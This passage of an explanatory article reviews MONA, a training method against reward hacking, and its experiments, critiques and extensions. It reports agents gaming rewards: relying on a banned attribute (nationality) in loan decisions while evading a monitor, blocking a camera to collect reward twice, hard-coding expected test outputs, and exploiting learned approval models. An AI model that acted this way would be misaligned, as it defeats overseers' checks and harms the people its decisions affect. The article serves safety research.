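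In the second setting, an agent summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA came close to this average, while ordinary training exceeded it. Changing only the nationality in an application greatly reduced the ordinarily trained agent's score, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality.

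The third setting was a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, after which a camera would end the episode. The agent could instead block the camera with a box, get both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarized the MONA team's released data. After ordinary training, the agent exploited the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

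Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the trick. MONA can therefore remove an exploit the agent has already learned, as well as keep it from discovering one. But the simulated overseer's approval in this setting came from a policy that already did the task as intended. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do the task well, though some planning horizons still gave strong performance without any exploitation.

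The researchers designed all three tasks to make exploitation easy to see. They left out a fourth task, in which two agents could have earned more by coordinating their bids across a series of auctions. Ordinary training never settled on coordination in that task, so there was no coordination for MONA to prevent.

### When the overseer judges by results

The researchers also used the loan task to test approval against contribution. They had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used that decision's score as the approval, which is much like labelling a step by sampling continuations. Training still optimized only one step at a time, but nationality again affected the decisions. Optimizing single steps is therefore not enough to prevent this if a step's score comes from outcomes.

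An overseer who imagines the outcome rather than observing it can make a similar mistake. Filan gives the example of an agent that sets up a company, where the overseer approves because they correctly foresee large profits but not the shady dealings that will produce them. The mistake requires this partial foresight, since an overseer who foresaw neither would have no reason to approve and one who foresaw both would object. Lindner accepts that this could happen, for instance if the approval came from a prediction market in which some traders had spotted the exploit, but he expects it to be rare when people think a plan through themselves.

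A theorem in the MONA paper raises the same difficulty. It shows that MONA finds the best policy for the task's reward if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, so looking one step ahead needn't reduce performance. But if the reward is flawed, the best policy under it may be the exploit, and approval based on a perfect forecast of reward would then favour every step towards the exploit. To be safe, the approval has to reflect what the overseer wants, even where the reward measures something else.

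### Good plans the overseer can't foresee

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may reduce performance, because an agent can't learn a brilliant plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. But they prove that if the approval is the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the MONA agent gets at least as much reward as the expert on average.

The two-decision example from Jia and colleagues shows the limits of this guarantee. If the expert policy goes left and then always takes the bad action, a MONA agent goes right and earns 2/3. This beats the expert, which earns 0, but the agent misses the reward of 1 available on the left because the expert undervalues going left.

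Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, think it would be unlikely to learn a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players and later turned out to be brilliant. Filan is more optimistic, because commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and looking ten moves ahead is often enough to see why a strange move works. He suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner is also hopeful about MONA, because he thinks people are better at judging ideas than at inventing them. He says he often recognizes a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

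Longer steps can recover some of the lost performance, since the agent can plan freely within a step. Lindner suggests making steps as long as possible without letting the model do irreversible harm within one. For a task that takes a day, a step might be an hour of work. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They thought MONA would become useful once developers could no longer do this.

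### Steps that only look good

MONA doesn't help when a single step earns undeserved approval. In the programming task, agents sometimes wrote code that listed the expected output for every test, and the researchers had to discourage this with a penalty for long programs. If a learned model supplies the approval, an agent can exploit that model within one step, as earlier sections showed for PRMs. Rewarding an agent's written reasoning can also make the reasoning less informative.

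In *MONA*, a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that exploits within one step are still the lesser problem, because a single step offers fewer ways to mislead an overseer and developers can limit what it can do. A commenter asked whether an agent would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. Shah replied that an overseer might approve a wrong click on a website but would then approve going back, so a weak agent would be inefficient rather than useless. That is plausible for clicks, but a later step can't undo a payment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind likewise expects that a very capable agent could still exploit approval, but with much less scope to do so.

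MONA only removes the reward for setting up a later exploit, so an agent could still carry out a harmful plan over many steps. Each step might happen to be the one the overseer likes best, or the agent might have acquired long-term goals in some other way.

### Learning the approval

According to Shah, most of the MONA team moved on to other work after the paper, and he hoped others would test the method on tasks that weren't chosen for being easy to exploit. Heath kept the grid world but replaced its exact approval with a learned one, which a real system would probably need. One classifier predicted the chance of intended behaviour, another predicted the chance of exploitation, and the approval was the difference between them.

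In the best run, the agent never exploited the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that rarely manages to push a box into the hole has little opportunity to exploit the reward, so the lack of exploitation is weak evidence of safety. The classifiers had also learned to predict this particular exploit, whereas MONA is meant to prevent exploits that the overseer can't recognize.
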